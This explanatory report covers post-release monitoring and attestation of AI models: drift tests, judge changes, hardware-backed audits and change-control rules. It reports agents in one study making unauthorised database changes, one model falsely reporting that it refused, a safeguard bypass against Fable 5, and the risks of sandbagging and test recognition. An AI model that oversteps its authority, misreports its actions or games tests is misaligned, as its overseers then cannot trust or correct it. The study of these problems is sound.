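Suppose an attestation states that Model Q succeeds in 3% to 10% of attempts "under standard conditions". If it also states the harness, budget and scoring rule, readers can expect a similar rate when someone uses the same version in the same way on similar tasks. They can also compare the result with another model's from the same protocol, after checking that the harness doesn't disadvantage either model.

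Model Q's success rate could rise above 10% with a better harness or a larger budget. It could also fall below 3% in ordinary use, because the test may have given the model feedback or extra attempts that a user wouldn't have.

A regulator can use the result of a standard test to compare models and decide which ones to examine further. Before waiving a safeguard, it should ask for a test run with at least the budget, tools and access a likely attacker would have. For an open-weight model, that includes fine-tuning.

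## Whether a result stays true after release

Model Q's attestation covers version 7.2 with a stated harness, token budget and scoring method. After release, the developer might train the model further or shorten its reasoning to save money. Customers might connect it to new tools, and attackers might find a way past its filters. If another AI model grades the answers, an update to that grader can also change the score, even if Model Q stays the same.

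A change in the score doesn't show whether the model, the attacks or the grader changed, and each calls for a different response. If the developer has changed the model, the assessor should test it again. If attackers have a new method, the old result is still accurate for the old conditions, but the assessor should add the method to the test. If the grader has changed, the assessor can have a single grader score the old and new answers together.

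Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, wants operators to monitor language models the way factories monitor production lines, with an alarm for when behaviour departs from its usual pattern. The operator could then recalibrate the system, bring in human reviewers or suspend a feature. Models do change under the same name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

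### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a model lost its clearance within three days of release, apparently without having changed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an export control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

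According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5's return to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. News reports rounded this to two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) or three (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*).

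The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

Officials took the bypass more seriously. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. It also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had used the same method. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised this concern with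 the company. The directive gave no details, so most of what outsiders know about the bypass comes from Anthropic.

A bypass like this doesn't affect Model Q's attestation, because the assessor measured the model's success rate with the misuse filters off, and getting around the filters can't make the model more capable than it was in that test. But if the assessor had instead attested that the filters stop 99% of requests for help with hacking, the bypass would have made that claim unreliable as soon as it was discovered. Claims about safeguards can go out of date faster than claims about capability because they depend on what attackers know.

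Anthropic then changed the system to fix the problem. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifier blocks. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often than before, so a different model would answer some of the questions in a coding test, and a score from early June might not hold in July. Anthropic didn't mention retraining Fable 5 in its account.

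### False alarms from repeated tests

An assessor could look for changes by repeating the same test every week. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the tests are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

An assessor would expect two or three false alarms a year from a model that never changed. If each one led to a suspension or a full re-test, developers would have good reason to complain, and officials would soon start ignoring the alarms.

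The Bonferroni correction would keep the total false-alarm rate for the year near 5% by limiting each test's rate to about 0.1%. But each test would then miss many moderate changes, and the assessor would have to decide the number of tests in advance. An assessor who began checking daily after a worrying news report would lose the guarantee.

### A running bet that nothing has changed

An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter how often the assessor looks at the results. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with $1 and can never borrow. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the gambler cannot make money on average, so a large profit is evidence that the claim is false.

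Suppose Model Q's success rate was 6% at release and the assessor wants to know if it has risen. Before each new attempt, the gambler stakes 12% of the pot on the model succeeding. At fair odds for a 6% chance, a success pays back $16.67 for each dollar staked. The pot therefore grows to 2.88 times its size after a success and shrinks to 0.88 times its size after a failure:

new pot = old pot × (1 + 2(x − 0.06))

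Here x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the rate is still 6%, the average multiplier is 0.06 × 2.88 + 0.94 × 0.88 = 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the pot will ever reach $20 to 1 in 20. The assessor can check the pot after every attempt for years and raise the alarm if it reaches $20, and the total risk of a false alarm never exceeds 5%.

| What happens next | Attempts so far | Pot |
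|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | $1.00 |
| Five failures | 5 | $0.53 |
| One success | 6 | $1.52 |
| Four failures | 10 | $0.91 |
| Two successes | 12 | $7.56 |
| Three failures | 15 | $5.15 |
| One success | 16 | $14.84 |
| One failure | 17 | $13.06 |
| One success | 18 | $37.60: alarm |

If the success rate had risen to 15% at the start, the alarm would sound after about 70 attempts on average. It would take longer if the rise came later, because a gambler who always stakes 12% loses money while the rate is unchanged. After 100 attempts at the old rate, the pot would typically be down to a third of a cent, and detecting the same rise would then take about 180 more attempts. Practical versions avoid much of this loss by basing each stake on earlier results and staking nothing when there is no sign of a change.

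The sequential test that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use before release works on a similar principle, but it stops once it has cleared or flagged the system, while a monitor has no set end. The monitor's guarantee also depends on the new tasks being as hard as the old ones. If the assessor switched to easier tasks, the pot would grow even if the model hadn't changed.

### A changed system or a changed judge

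Many companies use a strong language model as a judge to grade their product's answers, and they call in staff when the average score falls. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that the judge is usually someone else's model, and its provider can update it without notice. A falling score could then mean that the product is worse or that the judge is stricter.

Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already rated. The current judge re-rates one of these answers at regular intervals. Suppose people gave the anchor answers an average of 0.60 out of 1 and the judge originally gave them 0.65. If the judge's average later falls to 0.50, the judge must have changed, because the answers and human ratings are fixed and changes in the product can't affect them.

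One running bet tracks the product's scores, and another, which triggers the anchor alarm, tracks the gap between the judge's scores and human ratings. If only the product alarm goes off, the method concludes that the system has changed. If the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm, or within a set period after it, the method concludes that the judge has changed. The waiting period is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, which may set off the product alarm first.

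Li tested this on human-rated chatbot answers and on summaries of online posts, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. The judge rated one of 200 anchors after every five items. When Li replaced the judge with a newer, more lenient model, the monitor detected the change in all 60 chatbot streams and in 50 of the 60 summary streams. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the product's alarm responded only to falling scores and a lenient judge raises them.

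A stricter judge was harder to identify as the cause. On the chatbot answers, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other ten. In half of the 120 streams the product had also become worse, and attributing the change to the judge would hide that decline until someone fixed the judge and checked again. The anchors also have to be frequent enough. With only 50 anchors and one rating every 20 items, the monitor attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the product.

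Li compared the anchor test with what the study describes as standard industry practice, which is to run an ordinary statistical test on the most recent results every time a new one arrives. The standard practice raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of unchanged streams of summaries. Where the chatbot answers did change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change. The anchor test raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams.

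This problem matters less for tests that a computer can mark, such as whether Model Q has taken over a simulated server, because the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. It matters more when a model grades written work, such as plans for acquiring a weapon. Experts would need to rate the anchors for those tests, and update their ratings if they changed their minds about what makes a plan dangerous.

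### Damage that a single clean run misses

A bad result after release doesn't prove that anything has changed, because the model may have passed the original test by luck. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) gave AI agents 20 office tasks with access to a simulated company's database. After each run, a program compared the whole database with its original state to find changes the agent had no authority to make. One task involved a change that needed committee approval, and the correct behaviour was to stop and wait for it.

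Khurdi made 2,128 runs with nine models. Every model family damaged the database on at least one task, but no model did so on every run of any task. For the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage in the main set, a single run caused no damage 80% of the time on average. In a set of models that Khurdi held back for confirmation, the average was 57.5%, but only five combinations caused damage, fewer than the eight the study had required in advance.

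Claude Opus 4.6 made an unauthorised change in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task, so a single test run would have missed the problem 84% of the time. About 18 runs would bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If an assessor had passed the agent after one clean run and the agent had caused damage the next day, the developer might have spent weeks looking for an update that never happened. An assessor can recognise a change only by comparing failure rates, which requires enough runs at release to estimate the original rate.

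The choice of scorer also affected the results. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and then wrote that it had refused. Someone who graded only the transcript would have counted those 12 runs as safe refusals.

These percentages don't show how often agents cause damage in real companies. Khurdi wrote the tasks so that damage would be fairly common but not certain, and all the runs took place in one simulated environment.

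### What a drift instrument can't see

Kaplan's October 2026 study measures how small a change a test can detect in a model's disposition, meaning stable tendencies in its behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being switched off. The test compares the model's answers to the same questions before and after a change. One set has 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would turn down extra resources or access that it didn't need.

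Kaplan first compared each model with itself to measure how much the readings vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan then deliberately changed two small open models by fine-tuning them on 6,000 medical answers, a known share of which were subtly harmful. The smallest shifts the instrument could reliably detect were about 3 to 11 percentage points on the two main sets of questions, and 11 to 23 points on a smaller set of harmful requests. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

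One of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. The table shows how much less often it gave the safe answer about extra resources than a copy trained only on correct medical advice.

| Share of harmful advice in the training data | Change with reasoning on, in points | Change with reasoning off, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
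| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

When 75% of the advice was harmful, an assessor who tested the model with reasoning on would have detected no change. With the same parameters but reasoning turned off, Kaplan found that the model gave the safe answer 30 percentage points less often. Readings of the model's internal activity also changed steadily with the share of harmful advice. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, hid about four-fifths of the shift at 75%.

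Operators often shorten or turn off reasoning to cut costs. An attestation should therefore include the reasoning setting, and changing that setting should trigger a re-test even though the model's parameters stay the same.

The instrument can't detect changes in tendencies its questions don't cover, and a model that recognised the test could behave well only while being tested. Kaplan found no sign that test recognition had affected these results but couldn't rule it out. Readings of an unchanged model also differed by up to about three points between servers, so a small shift may come partly from the server. The study didn't test closed models or real updates by their providers.

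A judge's consistent errors cancel out in this kind of comparison only if the same judge grades both sets of answers. Kaplan advises keeping every answer so that a better judge can grade them later. That would also deal with the problem Li studied, because the new judge could grade the old answers too.

### Proving which model is in service

This monitoring works only if the assessor is testing the same model that customers use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes using hardware to prove this. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose memory is encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't see or alter what happens inside. The processor can also sign a statement of exactly which software the enclave loaded.

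The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one parameter of a model gives it a different one. An audit then goes as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and data.
2. An enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The processor signs a statement that this software made this key, and the developer and the auditor check the signature.
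3. The developer encrypts the model with the key and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the test. Neither can see what the other has sent.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result. It signs a record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and data, and publishes the record in a public log.
5. When the model goes into service, a new enclave loads it and compares its hash with the one in the log. If they differ, the enclave stops.
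6. Each answer to a user comes with a signed record that links it to the tested model and its result.

Before the audit, an enclave can make a smaller, less precise copy of the model and record that the copy came from the original. The developer can then have the copy audited and put the full model into service, but the two may not be equally capable. In the prototype, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.4% on a set of exam questions, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on a graphics processor (GPU). The two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in, so compression may not explain the whole gap. Still, a regulator worried about dangerous abilities shouldn't accept a test of the weaker copy as a test of the original.

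Schnabl and colleagues report that processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor (CPU) and $0.12 on a GPU. At these prices, the audit costs about 2.2 times as much as running the model on an ordinary CPU and about 48 times as much as on a GPU. They give the second figure as 21.7, which is approximately the ratio between the ordinary CPU and GPU costs.

Speed is a bigger obstacle than price. The enclave handled 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. At that speed, a single 50-million-token attempt at a cyber task would take about ten months. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, but when they wrote, these enclaves couldn't extend across several GPUs, which the largest models require.

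The signed record shows that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test. It can't make up for a poor test, weak elicitation or sandbagging, and it can't reveal a more capable model that the developer never submitted. Everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack some enclaves. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also give attackers more places to steal the model from.

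The record also has to cover more than the parameters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a hash of the parameters alone might be the same for both, although only one had the strong safeguards. To distinguish them, a developer would have to include the classifiers, instructions and tools in the hash, but then every small fix would change the hash.

### Checking a model from the outside

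Customers can't inspect the hardware behind most AI services, but they can compare a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Suppose the trusted copy answers "blue" to a question 70 times out of 100 and the service does so 45 times out of 100. If the two were the same model, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 3,000 comparisons. A real test compares whole answers to many questions. The project released a million answers from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions, so that others could develop better tests.

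*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this test on eight model configurations from three "shadow" services, which are unofficial providers that claim to offer well-known companies' models. The questions covered mathematics, science and safety. On the mathematics and science questions, one service's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that were statistically different from the official models'. A separate fingerprinting method supported this finding.

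A difference in answers doesn't prove fraud, since different settings or lower numerical precision can also cause one. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the test doesn't certify the service either. The test compares only the answers it collected, so a service could pass by using the genuine model for customers it suspected of testing and a cheaper one for everyone else.

Someone also has to supply the trusted copy. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the only reference for a closed model is the developer's own service. An outsider can therefore use the test to catch a dishonest reseller but not a developer who gave the assessor a different model. The assessor could check for that by keeping answers from the evaluation and later comparing them with the public service's answers. If the assessor repeated the comparison every week, it would need an anytime-valid version of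 the test to keep false alarms from accumulating.

### When to test again

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to update a model's risk assessment when they have reason to think that their grounds for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold. Triggers include further training, new tools, more computing for each answer, new uses, serious incidents or near misses, and evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate. If a developer makes a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Developers also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as for a model that hasn't changed.

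This list covers changes to the model, its surroundings and the test. But most of the triggers apply only to "material" changes, and the developer is the first to judge which changes are material. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about what was material in the case of Fable 5. Anthropic has since proposed rating a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. If a regulator set in advance the score at which a new test became compulsory, the developer would have less room to argue afterwards.

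The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles changes to medical devices that use AI more strictly. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes the agreed tests.

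For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test images. If a new version finds only 88%, the company can't release it under the plan. The company would normally need a new application to extend the software to children if the FDA had cleared it only for adults.

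| | EU Code of Practice | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any material change in the model, its use or the evidence about its risks | Particular changes that the manufacturer described in advance |
| Who decides whether a change qualifies | The developer at first; the European Commission can question its judgement | The manufacturer, under limits that the FDA has already authorised |
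| What an update must pass | A new risk assessment, using methods suited to the risk | The tests and pass marks in the plan |

An FDA plan fixes the pass mark before anyone has a result, as Levy and Perl want for AI certification, so the manufacturer has less discretion. Such a plan works best for a product with one intended use. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything its customers will do with it, or predict how further training will change it.

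A regulator could still use such plans for routine updates. Model Q's developer might agree in advance that it can release a faster version after testing it on 200 fresh tasks, if the top of the new range is no higher than the top of the old one. A new tool, a round of reinforcement learning or a change to the reasoning setting would need the full test. The developer would save money on small updates, and the assessor could spend more time on the updates most likely to matter.

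Change plans cover only what the developer does, but Fable 5 was taken off the market because of another company's discovery. An attestation therefore also needs an address where outsiders can report a bypass, a deadline for the assessor to reproduce it, and a rule for what happens to the model in the meantime.
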